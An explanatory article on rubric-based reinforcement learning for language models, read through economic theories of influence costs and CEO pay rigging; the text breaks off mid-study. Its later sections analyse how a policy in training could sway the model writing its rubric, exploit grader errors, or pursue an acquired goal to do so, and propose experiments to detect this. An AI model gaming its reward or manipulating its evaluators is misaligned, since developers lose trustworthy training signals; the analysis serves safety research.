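# Influence over rubric authors when the criteria for training language models are fixed

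## How a rubric becomes a reward, and who decides what

Large language models learn part of their behavior from feedback. Once a model can predict text, its developer has it answer many prompts, obtains a score for each answer, and adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. For several years the scores came mainly from raters, either people or other models, that judged each response as a whole at their own discretion. Developers increasingly use rubrics, written lists of weighted criteria that a grader checks one at a time. The rubric author, who chooses the criteria and weights, may be a panel of doctors, a company's safety team or another language model.

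Economists have studied a similar change inside firms. A manager with wide discretion attracts lobbying, and Paul Milgrom and John Roberts argued that limiting that discretion can reduce influence costs, roughly the effort that lobbying wastes and the bad decisions it causes. A rubric similarly limits the grader's discretion, but somebody has to write it, and pressure that no longer works on the grader may work on the author. The model in training might write or revise the criteria that score it, a closely related model might write them and happen to prefer the same kinds of answers, or a developer might pick criteria that favor a behavior it wants. To tell these cases apart, we need to know who makes which decision between the written criterion and the change in the model.

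### From a score to a change in the model

Researchers call the model in training the policy. Much rubric-based training uses an algorithm named Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematical problems. The policy writes a group of *G* responses to the same prompt, and each response *i* receives a reward $r_i$. The algorithm then computes how far each reward lies from the group's average, in units of the group's standard deviation:

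$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

The result $A_i$ is the response's advantage, which applies to every token (a word or piece of a word) in the response. The update makes tokens with a positive advantage more probable and tokens with a negative advantage less probable. GRPO also limits how much one update can change these probabilities and penalizes drift from a reference copy of the model.

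In this formula, a response's advantage depends only on how its reward compares with the others in its group. Rewards of 0.2 and 0.4 produce the same advantages as rewards of 0.7 and 0.9, and multiplying every reward by ten changes nothing. If all the responses earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from that prompt. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives this reliance on comparison as the reason GRPO often runs with many samples per prompt; the DeepSeek team drew 64 for each question. So whoever controls how the responses in a group are ranked controls the direction of training.

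### From an overall judgment to weighted criteria

Under the older method, raters compare or score responses, and the developer trains a second network, the reward model, to predict their preferences. Wolfe points out in *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL* that a preference label merges every consideration into one choice, so developers lose fine control over the criteria. Raters also fill gaps in their instructions with their own habits. In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) describe raters who, when ranking responses to messages about self-harm, favored those that gave a US suicide hotline number, which would not have helped users in other regions.

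A rubric replaces the single choice with a sum. In the version that Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, set out, criterion *k* has a weight $w_k$, positive for a desired property and negative for an undesirable one. The grader returns $g_k = 1$ if the property is present in the response and $g_k = 0$ if it is absent. The reward is

$$R = \frac{\sum_{w_k>0} w_k\,g_k \;+\; \sum_{w_k<0} |w_k|\,(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}$$

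The reward is the sum of the weights of the positive criteria that the response meets and the absolute weights of the negative criteria that it avoids, divided by the sum of all absolute weights, so it always lies between 0 and 1.

A rubric might have three criteria: the response is accurate (+5), it states a relevant caveat (+3), and it contains padding (−2). The absolute weights sum to 10. Response A is accurate, omits the caveat and has no padding, so it scores (5 + 2)/10 = 0.7. Response B is inaccurate, states the caveat and is padded, so it scores 3/10 = 0.3. In a group of only these two, A has an advantage of +1 and B of −1 (using the population standard deviation), and the policy moves toward A.

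If the author changes the weights to +2, +6 and −2, they still sum to 10 in absolute value, but A now scores (2 + 2)/10 = 0.4 and B scores 6/10 = 0.6. The advantages swap, and the policy moves toward the inaccurate, padded answer even though the grader's verdicts are the same. A scores higher than B whenever the weights on accuracy and padding together exceed the weight on the caveat, so the author could also have reversed the original ranking by raising only the caveat's weight from 3 to above 7.

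### Rule-based rewards and Rubrics as Rewards

Written principles were used in this kind of training before rubrics in the present sense were. Mu and his co-authors at OpenAI compare their work with two earlier systems, Constitutional AI and Sparrow. Constitutional AI used general principles ("choose the response that is less harmful"), which Mu and his co-authors say left the model "a large amount of discretion to decide what is harmful." Sparrow used narrower rules but relied on more than 14,000 human-annotated conversations.

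OpenAI's alternative was the rule-based reward, which it has used in safety training since it launched GPT-4, according to *Improving Model Safety Behavior with Rule-Based Rewards*. Researchers break the desired behavior into yes-or-no propositions, such as that a refusal contains a short apology or that it judges the user. They then write rules for which combinations are ideal, tolerable or unacceptable for each type of request. A grader model estimates how likely each proposition is to be true of a response. The total reward is a weighted sum of these estimates plus the score from an ordinary reward model for helpfulness.

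In their main experiments, the OpenAI researchers generated four sample responses per prompt, ranked them by the rules, and had an optimizer find weights under which the better response in each pair scored at least one point higher. In a side experiment, they set the weights by hand, from +1 for an ideal response down to −1 for one with disallowed content. When they multiplied all of these weights by ten, the share of refusals in the ideal style rose from 2.9% to 67.5%. Such a multiplication would cancel out in the normalized formula above, but OpenAI combined the rule score with a separate helpfulness score, so its overall scale mattered too.

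In human evaluations, the model trained on rules complied with 97.0% of legitimate requests, compared with 84.7% for a model trained on raters' safety data. It avoided unsafe content in 97.3% of cases, compared with 100% for the other model, so needless refusals fell a lot for a small loss of safety. However, the evaluators were members of the research team who knew the company's content policy well. The comparison is good evidence that the rules conveyed their authors' intentions to the model more accurately than raters did, but it doesn't show whether those intentions were right.

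Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, extended the approach from safety to medicine and science, and from one set of rules per type of request to a separate rubric for each prompt. They used about 20,000 prompts in each field. GPT-4o wrote the medical rubrics and o3-mini the scientific ones, both working from reference answers. Each rubric had 7 to 20 criteria. The model that wrote the rubric also labeled each criterion Essential, Important, Optional or Pitfall, and the researchers turned the labels into weights of 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9. They phrased pitfalls positively, as in "avoids misinformation," which is arithmetically equivalent to a negative weight in the formula above. The policy, Qwen2.5-7B, wrote 16 responses per prompt, and GPT-4o-mini graded them.

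Rubric training beat training on a plain 1–10 rating by up to a relative 31% on HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, and by 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions. The best results came from a variant in which the grader read the whole rubric and then gave one overall score. This variant restores some of the discretion that a rubric is supposed to remove, because the grader again decides how much each criterion counts. A fixed list of criteria therefore limits the grader's discretion only as far as the method of combining them does.

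The same researchers also compared rubric authors, using 3,500 HealthBench prompts for which physicians had already written rubrics. The policy trained with the physicians' rubrics scored 34.8%. With model-written rubrics, the policy scored 35.9% when the rubrics were based on reference answers and 32.0% when they were not. The 1.1-point difference between the physicians' rubrics and the model's rubrics based on reference answers is too small to favor either. The reference answer seems to have mattered more than who wrote the rubric, and whoever supplies that answer has already decided much of what the criteria will reward.

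### Practice in 2026

Having experts write rubrics is expensive. HealthBench needed 262 physicians to write 48,562 criteria for 5,000 dialogues, and the survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) names this cost as the direct motive for automation. A second survey, *The Rules of the Game* (Liu, Jin and colleagues), sorts the ways of building rubrics into four families. In the first, a model writes criteria from the prompt alone or with a reference answer. In the second, it compares a preferred response with a rejected one and lists what separates them. In the third, it drafts criteria and then tests, splits and prunes them. In the fourth, it keeps revising them while the policy trains. Of the 19 representative methods in the survey's table, 14 fix the rubric before training and 5 allow changes during it.

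In most papers from the second half of 2026, a separate model writes the rubrics in advance. *From Refuse to Richness* (2026), which concerns factual errors in long answers, used rubrics written by GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash. The researchers chose that pair after a pilot on 75 questions, in which its rubrics covered the content of answers from a varied set of models. *RubricArmor* (2026) generated rubrics for 2,000 queries from real chatbot users and trained three policies on them with GRPO. *Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipeline that samples several rubrics, keeps the one that best separates example responses, adds criteria for overlooked flaws and removes shallow ones. The pipeline needs no human labels. The researchers used rubrics from physicians and other experts only to evaluate it, and found that scores from its rubrics agreed with scores from the expert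 rubrics 9% better than those of the best rival generator.

A rubric can also have more than one author. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), DeepSeek-V4-Pro condensed existing rubrics of 20 to 30 items into two to five broader dimensions before training began. Many of the original rubrics came from RubricHub, a collection produced by an automated pipeline. So one set of models wrote many of the criteria, another model decided how to group them, and a separate grader gave a yes or no on each dimension.

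### Who holds each decision

*A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) distinguishes the policy, the rubric generator (a model that acts as rubric author), the grader, and the rule that combines the grader's verdicts. Influence also depends on how prompts are paired with rubrics and when a rubric may change. The table shows who usually makes each decision, though individual systems vary, especially where the policy writes its own criteria.

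| Decision | Experts write the rubric | A separate model writes it | The policy writes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which criteria | Experts, within the developer's brief | The rubric generator, from the developer's instructions and any reference answer | The policy, from the developer's instructions |
| Which weights | Experts, or an optimizer that fits a ranking they chose | The generator, or researchers who convert its labels into numbers | The policy, or a formula the developer set |
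| Which rubric for which prompt | The developer, sometimes through an automatic classifier | The developer, who selects the prompts and filters the rubrics | The policy for the prompt at hand; the developer selects the prompts |
| Whether a response meets a criterion | The grader, usually a model | The grader, usually a different model from the author | The grader, which may be a separate model or the policy itself |
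| When the rubric may change | The developer, usually between training runs | The developer, before training or on a schedule | The developer permits changes; the policy supplies them |

Pairing prompts with rubrics can determine which behavior is rewarded before any grading starts. In OpenAI's system, an automatic labeler decided whether a request called for compliance, a firm refusal or a gentler one, and each type had its own rules. Human labels agreed with the labeler 85% of the time when it chose compliance, 90% when it chose a firm refusal and 96% when it chose a gentle one. A mislabeled request is graded by the wrong rules, so even a flawless grader would reward the wrong behavior. Gunjal and colleagues also tried a single generic rubric for every prompt and found that it did worse than rubrics written for each one, because it missed what particular prompts required.

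Of the roles in the table, the grader is the one a rubric is meant to constrain. Graders still make errors that a policy can learn to exploit, and they can occur no matter who wrote the criteria.

Liu and colleagues give three main reasons to let a rubric change during training. First, as the policy improves, nearly all of its responses may come to satisfy the criteria, which is known as saturation, and the rubric can then no longer be used to distinguish good responses from better ones. Second, a fixed list gives the policy time to find superficial ways of meeting it. Third, in long tasks, where a model acts over many steps, some kinds of failure appear only once the policy explores, so an author can hardly foresee them before training. One system in their survey, DR Tulu, revises its rubrics after each round of training based on the policy's latest responses and keeps only the criteria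 that still separate them. The policy's behavior therefore affects the criteria, even though a fixed procedure governs the updates. The policy has even more influence in systems where it writes the criteria itself.

In all three columns, the developer still chooses the instructions to the author, the prompts, the grader and the schedule. Research papers on rubrics rarely examine how developers make these choices. Mu and colleagues treated the design of refusal policies as outside the scope of their work, and assumed that the "relevant stakeholders" had already deliberated and agreed on what the model should refuse and how.

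## Why fixed criteria could move influence to their authors

Concern about who writes the criteria begins with an older concern about managers. Employees care about many decisions that their contracts don't cover, such as who gets a promotion or a good shift. Workers usually can't respond to a bad decision by simply leaving, because changing jobs is hard. Milgrom (1987), in *Employment Contracts, Influence Activities and Efficient Organization Design*, noted that contracts rarely compensate workers for what happens after they are hired. Employees therefore waste time trying to sway managers who have discretion. In a 1988 journal paper, Milgrom proposed limiting that discretion, especially for decisions that matter a great deal to employees and little to the organization.

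Flight schedules seem to fit this description. An airline needs a crew on every flight but may not care much which qualified person is on it, while the crew members care a lot. The American Prospect (2023) recounts that stewardesses at United won a union contract in 1946 that let them bid for flights by seniority, so they no longer depended on managers for their schedules. Their union negotiated the rule, so some of the people it governed helped write it.

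### Why a decision maker can't simply ignore influence

*An Economic Approach to Influence Activities in Organizations* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1988) assumes that only the people with a stake in a decision have direct access to the relevant information. A division head, for example, knows best what a new machine would add to output, but also wants the machine. A manager who already knew everything relevant could ignore division heads, but a manager who relies on them for information would lose it by refusing to listen to their lobbying.

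Milgrom and Roberts developed the argument in a chapter on bargaining and influence costs in *Perspectives on Positive Political Economy*, edited by Alt and Shepsle (1990). They separate two dangers of giving someone authority. The first is that the person may misuse it on their own initiative, for instance by promoting a protégé or taking a bribe. An organization can reduce this danger by appointing honest and capable people. The second is influence costs, which remain even then because an honest manager still relies on reports from people with a stake in the decision.

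A manager could promise in advance to ignore all attempts at influence, or to punish them. Milgrom and Roberts accept that this sometimes works, but they object that the manager will often have a good reason to break the promise later. Suppose a firm encourages hard work by announcing that it will promote its most productive employee. When the position opens, the year's work is already done, and the firm would do better to promote whoever has the best training and credentials for the new job. Employees can foresee this, so they spend part of the year improving their credentials. Economists call such a promise dynamically inconsistent, meaning that the person who made it will later prefer to break it.

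Milgrom and Roberts illustrate the problem with Tenneco, then the largest conglomerate in the United States, which bought Houston Oil and Minerals in late 1980 and resolved to run it as an independent subsidiary. Houston had paid key people large production bonuses, and a Tenneco executive explained that the company had to apply one standard of compensation to everyone. Within a year, Tenneco had lost 34% of Houston's managers and 25% of its exploration staff. Milgrom and Roberts think executives probably misjudged the effect of cutting pay, or employees elsewhere in Tenneco envied Houston's bonuses and pressed for equal treatment. Their explanation is conjecture about a single case, but the case shows why a resolution not to intervene is weak protection when the power to intervene remains.

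It may seem that a sufficiently shrewd manager could avoid the waste by discounting whatever interested people report. Gibbons (2009), in *Inside Organizations*, uses a small model to show why this fails. A principal must choose a decision *d* and wants it to match an unknown state of the world *s*, such as the true productivity of a project. An agent wants the decision to be higher than that by an amount $\Delta$. Neither of them knows *s*. Both see a signal, which equals *s* plus random noise plus the agent's lobbying $\ell$. The principal subtracts the amount of lobbying that she expects, then averages the result with her prior estimate, giving the signal a weight $\varphi$ between 0 and 1. In equilibrium her expectation is correct, and the agent lobbies until

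$$k'(\ell) = 2\,\Delta\,\varphi$$

where $k'(\ell)$ is the cost of a little more lobbying. The agent lobbies more when the two disagree more and when the principal relies more on the signal.

Attempts to influence a decision can waste effort even if nobody is fooled. If $\Delta = 1$, $\varphi = 0.5$ and lobbying by $\ell$ takes effort worth $\ell^2/2$, the agent chooses $\ell = 1$ and the principal subtracts exactly 1. Her decision is the same as it would have been without lobbying, but he has spent effort worth 0.5. He would do worse by stopping, because she would still subtract 1 and the decision would be too low for him. They can't both settle on no lobbying either, because if she expected none, his best response would be to lobby by 2/3.

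### Three kinds of influence cost

The effort in Gibbons's model belongs to the first of three kinds of cost that Milgrom and Roberts list. This kind includes time spent finding out what is on the agenda and ordinary work that people do differently because of how it will look. For example, a manager may turn down a risky but profitable investment because a failure would hurt his career.

Influence can also lead to worse decisions. In Gibbons's model, the principal can undo the distortion because she knows exactly what the agent wants. Milgrom and Roberts describe a contrasting case, the US Congress, which depends on the military for information about military spending. Congress can't distinguish real concern about national security from rivalry between the services or personal ambition. Even if it understood everyone's motives, it would still have to guess what they knew.

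The remaining cost comes from the precautions. A firm that restricts communication makes some decisions without information it could have had. A firm that promotes by seniority will sometimes put a less able person in an important job. Milgrom and Roberts count these losses as influence costs because the firm would not need the precautions if nobody tried to influence its decisions.

So a rule that looks inefficient can be worth having if it prevents more waste than it causes. Promotion by seniority gives employees little to gain from flattering the boss, since flattery doesn't add years of service. Milgrom and Roberts argue that large Japanese firms could involve employees so heavily in decisions because promotion by seniority, lifetime employment for key decision makers and small pay differences within an age group left employees with less to win or lose personally from those decisions.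 In their 1988 paper, they also considered paying people directly to spend their time productively. They concluded that an efficient organization would do so only as a last resort, after changing who takes part in decisions and the criteria for making them.

Some experimental evidence supports this reasoning. In a laboratory study, Corgnet, Martin and Ndodjang let some participants try to influence managers' decisions about rewards. These attempts were pervasive and significantly lowered performance, because the managers responded by offering weaker incentives. Equal pay worked better when influence was possible than when it wasn't, as one would expect if rigid pay protects against lobbying.

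### Powell's model of rigid practices

Powell (2013), in *An Influence-Cost Model of Organizational Practices and Firm Boundaries*, extends the signal model to work out how much lobbying a rule must prevent to outweigh its drawbacks. Two managers, L and R, work together and disagree about two decisions. They might be planning a marketing campaign, with one wanting to stress the product's durability and the other its novelty. The manager without control can skew the evidence, for example by rephrasing the questions put to a focus group.

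Suppose L controls both decisions. Let $\alpha_L$ and $\alpha_R$ stand for how much each manager cares about getting the decisions right by their own standard, and let $\Delta$ be the distance between their ideal decisions. R's effort on influence is then $2\alpha_R\Delta\varphi$, and with Powell's quadratic cost function it costs half the square of that. The managers can prevent it with a closed-door policy, under which L receives no signal and decides on prior knowledge alone. They lose the information in the signal, which is worth more when the initial uncertainty, measured by the variance *v*, is large. Powell's assumptions imply that the closed door is better when

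$$2\,\alpha_R^2\,\Delta^2\,\varphi^2 \;>\; (\alpha_L+\alpha_R)\,\varphi\, v$$

The left side is the influence cost saved, and the right side is the value of the information lost. If both managers care equally ($\alpha_L = \alpha_R = 1$), $\Delta = 1$ and $\varphi = 0.5$, closing the door saves 0.5 and loses *v*. The managers should therefore close it if *v* = 0.25, but leave it open and accept the lobbying if *v* = 1.

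Powell's main result covers both who should have control and how rigid the rules should be. Putting one manager in charge of everything makes influence more wasteful, because the other manager then directs all of his effort at one person and gives up increasingly important work to do so. Rigid practices are therefore most useful where control is unified, and rules should be stricter inside firms than between them. The model could also explain why firms with seemingly bad management practices tend to perform worse. Firms with more internal disagreement perform worse anyway, and they also have more reason to adopt rigid practices. Forcing such a firm to drop a rigid practice could make its performance worse, unless it had adopted the practice by mistake.

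A rubric is less drastic than shutting off communication entirely, because the grader still reads the whole response, though it should count only what the criteria cover. Powell allows for something similar in a version where managers shut off some lines of communication and keep others.

Powell notes that a rigid practice works only if the managers can commit to it. Once the rule has discouraged lobbying, both managers would gain by dropping it at the last minute and using the information. Powell suggests that firms commit by overloading executives' schedules, appointing people who go by the book, or deciding early, before the information arrives. Fixing a rubric before training is a way of deciding early. Powell also discusses handing control to an unbiased but uninformed person at headquarters. Powell doesn't model this case but expects that it could produce good decisions but also heavy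 influence. The same might be true of a rubric author who has no stake in the outcome but has to learn from others what a good response looks like.

### The rule also has an author

In a short passage on constitutional limits on government and similar limits inside firms, Milgrom and Roberts's 1990 chapter notes that somebody must decide on the rules that limit discretion, either centrally or through bargaining, and that "presumably their general applicability renders the stakes large." They expected the cost of influence over rule making to be small if the organization sets the rules so far in advance that nobody can predict much about who will gain from them. Changing the rules should also be slow and difficult, or require nearly everyone affected to agree.

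Milgrom and Roberts therefore already recognize that people will try to influence the rules. The extension is to treat the rule's author as a second target, to ask how much of the pressure on the original decision maker shifts to that author, and to apply the question to the training of language models. Powell's model leaves little room for such pressure because its two managers agree on control and practices at the start and can pay each other freely, so they choose whatever is best for them jointly. Most people subject to a rule don't get to negotiate it under those conditions.

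Limits on damages in lawsuits show how fixing a rule could move pressure to whoever sets it. Milgrom and Roberts explain these limits as a way to reduce the effort litigants spend trying to win large, unpredictable awards. But a legislature has to set the limit, which gives insurers and trial lawyers a reason to lobby it. Similarly, an executive whose bonus follows a formula has less reason to flatter the board at the end of the year and more reason to care who sets the targets at the start.

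Rubrics meet the conditions in the 1990 chapter to varying degrees. A rubric fixed before training is hard to change during the run. Its effects may still be easy to predict, since a developer that adds a criterion for short apologies knows which responses will score higher. The stakes are higher for a sentence in the instructions to a rubric generator, which can affect thousands of rubrics, than for a rubric that applies to only one prompt.

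### A small model of where the pressure goes

This illustrative model uses invented numbers. Someone can spend effort $e$ on influencing a decision maker through a particular channel. Each unit of effort yields a private benefit of $b$, which is 0 if the channel is closed. The effort costs $e^2/2$, so the net benefit is greatest at $e = b$, where the cost is $b^2/2$.

Suppose *b* is 0.6 for the rater under discretion. There is no rubric, so *b* is 0 for the author, and the total cost is 0.6²/2 = 0.18. Once the criteria are fixed, the rater has only small judgments left to make, so *b* for the rater falls to 0.1 and the rater's part of the cost falls to 0.005. The change in the total cost depends on *b* for the author.

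| Arrangement | Rater's *b* | Author's *b* | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discretion | 0.6 | 0 | 0.18 |
| Fixed criteria, author out of reach | 0.1 | 0 | 0.005 |
| Fixed criteria, author partly open to influence | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.13 |
| Fixed criteria, author very open to influence | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.41 |

Fixing the criteria removes nearly all of the cost if nobody can influence the author. When the author's *b* is 0.5, the author is almost as easy to influence as the rater was, and fixing the criteria still lowers the cost slightly. At 0.9, fixing them more than doubles the cost. The cost is the same with or without fixed criteria when the author's *b* is about 0.59.

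This comparison assumes that the rule governs a single decision. Suppose instead that it governs ten similar decisions that ten raters would otherwise make separately. Discretion then costs 10 × 0.18 = 1.8. Under the rule, an argument that persuades the author affects all ten decisions. If a unit of effort on the author gains *c* for each decision, the author's *b* is 10*c*, and influencing the author costs $(10c)^2/2 = 50c^2$. Adding 0.05 for the remaining pressure on the ten raters, the rule has the lower total cost only if *c* is below about 0.19, compared with 0.59 for a single decision. Pressure on the author grows with the number of decisions, and its cost grows with the square of that number, for the same reason that unified control has a high cost in Powell's model.

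The model covers only wasted effort, leaving out the benefits of consistent criteria and the harm from a bad rule, which would affect all ten decisions. It also assumes that someone chooses how hard to lobby by weighing the effort against the benefits, which reasonably describes an employee but not a policy in training.

### When training rewards influence on the author

A policy can influence its rubric author without foresight or intention. If some of its responses happen to sway the author and score higher as a result, training can reinforce whatever swayed the author. This happens only if the rubric depends on the policy's outputs and the algorithm credits the resulting change in reward to those outputs.

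To see how the conditions work, let *z* be the text that the rubric author sees and *y* the response that the grader scores. The policy writes both, and they may be the same text. The update to the policy's parameters $\theta$ is roughly

$$\text{update} \;\propto\; A\,\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y) + m\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(z)\big]$$

*A* is the advantage, and each term beginning with $\nabla_\theta$ is the direction in which to move the parameters to make the text in that term more likely. The number *m* is 1 if the algorithm credits the reward to *z* and 0 if it doesn't. When *z* and *y* are the same text, the first term already credits it, so the second drops out. If the rubric is the same whatever *z* contains, *z* can't raise the advantage by changing the criteria. If the rubric does depend on *z* but *z* gets no credit, the policy affects its criteria without being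 rewarded for it.

A rubric does not meet the condition of dependence if its author writes it before training and never sees the policy's responses. The policy can still exploit the grader's mistakes, but doing so doesn't change the rubric.

When the author revises the rubric after each round, as in DR Tulu, the criteria depend on the policy's outputs. But the new rubric scores the next round's responses, and an algorithm such as GRPO credits those scores only to those responses, so the earlier responses that prompted the revision receive no credit for it. The rubric may still drift toward whatever the policy tends to write, which could be harmful, but the drift would be a side effect of the revision procedure rather than something training teaches the policy to cause.

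Both conditions hold when the author reads a group of responses, writes the rubric and has the grader score the same responses. Suppose responses A and B are both accurate, and the rubric's only criterion is accuracy, with a weight of +5. Both score 5/5 and have an advantage of zero. Suppose A also contains a summary table. The author notices it and adds a criterion for such tables, with a weight of +2. A now scores 7/7 and B scores 5/7, so A has an advantage of +1 and B has an advantage of −1. Training then makes summary tables more likely, whether or not they help the reader.

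The kind of influence that training reinforces also depends on which responses share a rubric. If the author drops a difficult criterion that A and B both fail, their scores rise equally, so the leniency gives neither an advantage under GRPO. But if each response has its own rubric, a response with a more lenient rubric can outscore the others. This is a particular risk when the policy writes its own criteria and the algorithm applies the reward to the rubric's text as well as the answer.

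Even then, the policy has to happen to produce a response that sways the author before training can reinforce it. An employee, by contrast, can work out in advance what would impress the boss.

The conditions don't rule out every way a model could come to influence its rubric author. A developer could train several versions of a model, let each affect its own rubric, and keep the version with the highest score. The developer's selection would then reward influence even if the training algorithm didn't. A capable model might also try to sway its rubric author because of a goal it had acquired earlier in training. That goal wouldn't have come from the current reward, so removing the credit for influence wouldn't necessarily stop the model.

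The analogy with Milgrom and Roberts holds best when the rubric's author needs information from the policy's responses. For example, a developer that wants to revise a saturated rubric will look to the responses to see what it is missing, much like a firm that wants to change its promotion criterion after the year's work is done. Employees who foresee the change will act on it, but training rewards the policy for doing so only if the credit reaches the outputs that caused the change.

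### Telling influence apart from shared tastes and developers' choices

A rubric can favor a policy without the policy having influenced anyone. A closely related model may write criteria that reward the policy's habits because it shares them. It could do this before the policy had produced any responses, so nobody would be exerting influence in the economists' sense. The nearest case in Milgrom and Roberts is the executive who favors a protégé without any lobbying. A developer may also select criteria that reward a behavior it wants, such as brevity or caution. That is the ordinary purpose of training, and whether it is objectionable depends on the behavior and on who bears the consequences. Outsiders who press the developer to adopt certain criteria do exert influence in the economists' sense, but the policy does not.

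In all three cases, an observer might see a policy that scores well on criteria that suit it. Experiments could tell the cases apart by changing one part of the setup at a time.

| Change to the arrangement | If the policy sways the author | If the author shares the policy's preferences | If the developer chose the criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop crediting reward to the outputs the author sees | The tilt should stop growing | The tilt should remain | The tilt should remain |
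| Replace the author with an unrelated model | The tilt may return as training continues | The tilt should shrink | The tilt should largely remain |
| Keep the author but give it neutral instructions | The tilt may remain | The tilt should remain | The tilt should shrink |

The best evidence that a policy sways its rubric author would come from two otherwise identical training runs. In one, the author would see the policy's own responses, and in the other, responses from a separate run, so that the rubrics changed just as often but the policy couldn't affect them. Influence would be the likely explanation if the criteria moved toward the policy's habits only in the first run, and did so more strongly when the algorithm credited the reward to the outputs the author saw. A rising rubric score wouldn't be enough, since any successful training raises it.

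Researchers could detect shared preferences without training a model. They could have several models write rubrics for the same prompts, then use each rubric to score a fixed set of responses from several model families. To show shared preferences, each model's rubrics would have to favor its own family more than the other models' rubrics favor that family. If all the rubrics favored the same family, that family might have written better answers.

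Evidence about developers would come mainly from documents, such as the instructions to the rubric author, successive drafts of the criteria and the reasons for changing them. An experiment can show that the instructions cause a tilt, but not why the developer wrote them. Showing that an outside party influenced the developer would require evidence of what that party asked for and how the criteria changed afterward.

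These explanations can be true at the same time. For example, a developer might choose a related model as author and let it revise the rubric after reading the policy's responses. Each test would then remove only part of the tilt.

A tilt toward the policy's habits isn't always harmful, because the policy's responses may alert an author to a useful criterion the author had overlooked. Milgrom and Roberts similarly allowed that influence activities may benefit an organization. To tell improvement from waste, researchers need a measure of quality that neither the policy nor the rubric author has shaped, such as blind judgments by people who haven't seen the rubric.

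## Evidence from company pay schemes

Like a rubric, a bonus plan sets in advance the measures that will decide someone's reward. The people it pays often have access to whoever chose those measures, so company pay offers some evidence on whether fixed criteria stop influence or redirect it. Chief executives are the obvious first case because the board that sets their pay also works closely with them.

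### Changing the weights after the results are in

Morse, Nanda and Seru (2011) argue in *Are Incentive Contracts Rigged by Powerful CEOs?* that some powerful chief executives get their boards to shift weight toward whichever performance measures have turned out well, a practice they call rigging.

Suppose a bonus depends on the average of a company's accounting return and its stock return, weighted equally. If the accounting return is 12% and the stock return is 2%, the bonus should be based on a result of 7%. If the board raises the weight on the accounting return to 0.8, the result becomes 10%, although the company has done no better. If the two returns were swapped, giving the stock return a weight of 0.8 would also produce 10%. The gain is the amount of weight moved times the gap between the measures, here 0.3 × 10 = 3 percentage points. An executive who can shift weight to the better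 measure therefore gains most when the measures differ most, and loses little from a bad result on one of them.

In Morse and colleagues' model, executives can rig their pay because they know more than shareholders and because pay contracts are opaque. The model predicts more rigging where the chief executive has more power over the board, where the company depends more on the executive's own skills, and where its prospects are more uncertain. It also predicts that rigging harms the company. The researchers found support for all of these predictions in a large panel of US firms from 1992 to 2003, and concluded that more independent boards would probably reduce rigging.

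"Are Incentive Contracts Rigged by Powerful CEOs?" (Morse, Nanda and Seru, 2011) estimates that rigging, in which executives influence which measures determine their pay, accounts for at least 10% of the link between their incentive pay and performance. In a firm where rigging was one standard deviation above the mean, firm value later fell by 4.8% and operating return on assets (operating profit relative to what the firm owns) by 7.5%. If these estimates are right, executives receive part of their apparent performance pay because they can influence the choice of measures.

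Wan (2014), in *Incentive Contracts are not Rigged by Powerful CEOs*, objected that almost all firms change their executives' contracts afterwards, including firms with weak chief executives. A board might do so for good reasons, for instance because a measure turned out to say little about how well the executive had worked. Economists call such a revision optimal contracting. Wan's main statistical point concerns how to separate this general habit from the effect of power. Let *M* be the better of the two performance measures and *P* the chief executive's power. In simplified form, the pay equation is

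$$\text{pay} = \dots + \beta M + \gamma\,(M \times P)$$

Here β is how much all firms pay for the better measure, and γ is how much more they pay for it when the executive is powerful. The original analysis included the product term but not the term for *M* alone. Suppose pay rises by $100 for each point of *M* in every firm, regardless of power. Half the firms have *P* = 1 and half have *P* = 3, and *M* averages zero and varies equally in both groups. An equation with only the product term would estimate γ at $40, so power would seem to raise pay when it has no effect.

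When Wan added the missing term, the estimated effect of power fell by 55% and was no longer statistically significant. Wan also argued that newly hired executives distort the results, since they often receive large starting packages and can't have rigged a contract made before they arrived. The findings also depended on how industry performance was adjusted for and how extreme values were treated.

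Morse, Nanda and Seru (2014) replied in *Compensation Rigging by Powerful CEOs* that optimal contracting can't explain why firms lose value after the weights shift. They also disputed Wan's data. Wan had standardized the performance measures differently, which left accounting returns 14 percentage points higher than stock returns. If one measure is nearly always higher, the better measure rarely changes, so the estimate rests on a few unusual cases. They conceded that their original paper could have offered more evidence from comparisons between firms, then supplied some and concluded "even more strongly" that powerful executives sway boards.

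It seems safest to treat the effect of power as plausible but unsettled. Wan's correction reduced the estimate to 45% of its original size, too imprecise to distinguish from zero, but the size of that reduction depends on a standardization that the original researchers reject. The loss of value counts against the view that boards were simply improving their contracts. But it is a correlation, and a board might also rewrite a contract to keep an executive it fears losing as the business weakens. Neither side observed anyone lobbying a board, and Morse and colleagues say it would be difficult to identify which executives were rigging their pay.

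There is also evidence that boards use later discretion well. *Do CEOs deserve their raises?*, a 2017 conference paper, examined salary increases that often had only "subjective" reasons, or none. An investor who bought shares in firms that gave such raises, and bet against firms that left salaries alone, would have earned 2% to 4% a year more than expected, so the raises seem to have reflected real information about the companies' prospects. Salary reviews were part of the arrangement, so this finding doesn't contradict the claim that boards adjust bonus weights under pressure. But it means that a decision made after the results are known is, by itself, weak evidence of influence.

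These contracts fixed very little, which is the detail that matters most to someone designing a rubric. The board wrote the criteria, could change them after seeing the results, and disclosed little about either step. Morse and colleagues recommend that companies publish the terms of incentive contracts in advance, which would make any later change of weights visible, whatever the reason.

### What a fixed pay rule prevents

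The laboratory study mentioned earlier is useful because company records can't show how much influence would have occurred under another rule. In *On the Merit of Equal Pay*, Corgnet, Martin and colleagues (2019) report two experiments, one with a manager who decides pay and one without. Participants earned money for their group by adding up tables of 36 numbers. In some sessions they could also press a button that inflated their recorded output but froze their screen for 30 seconds.

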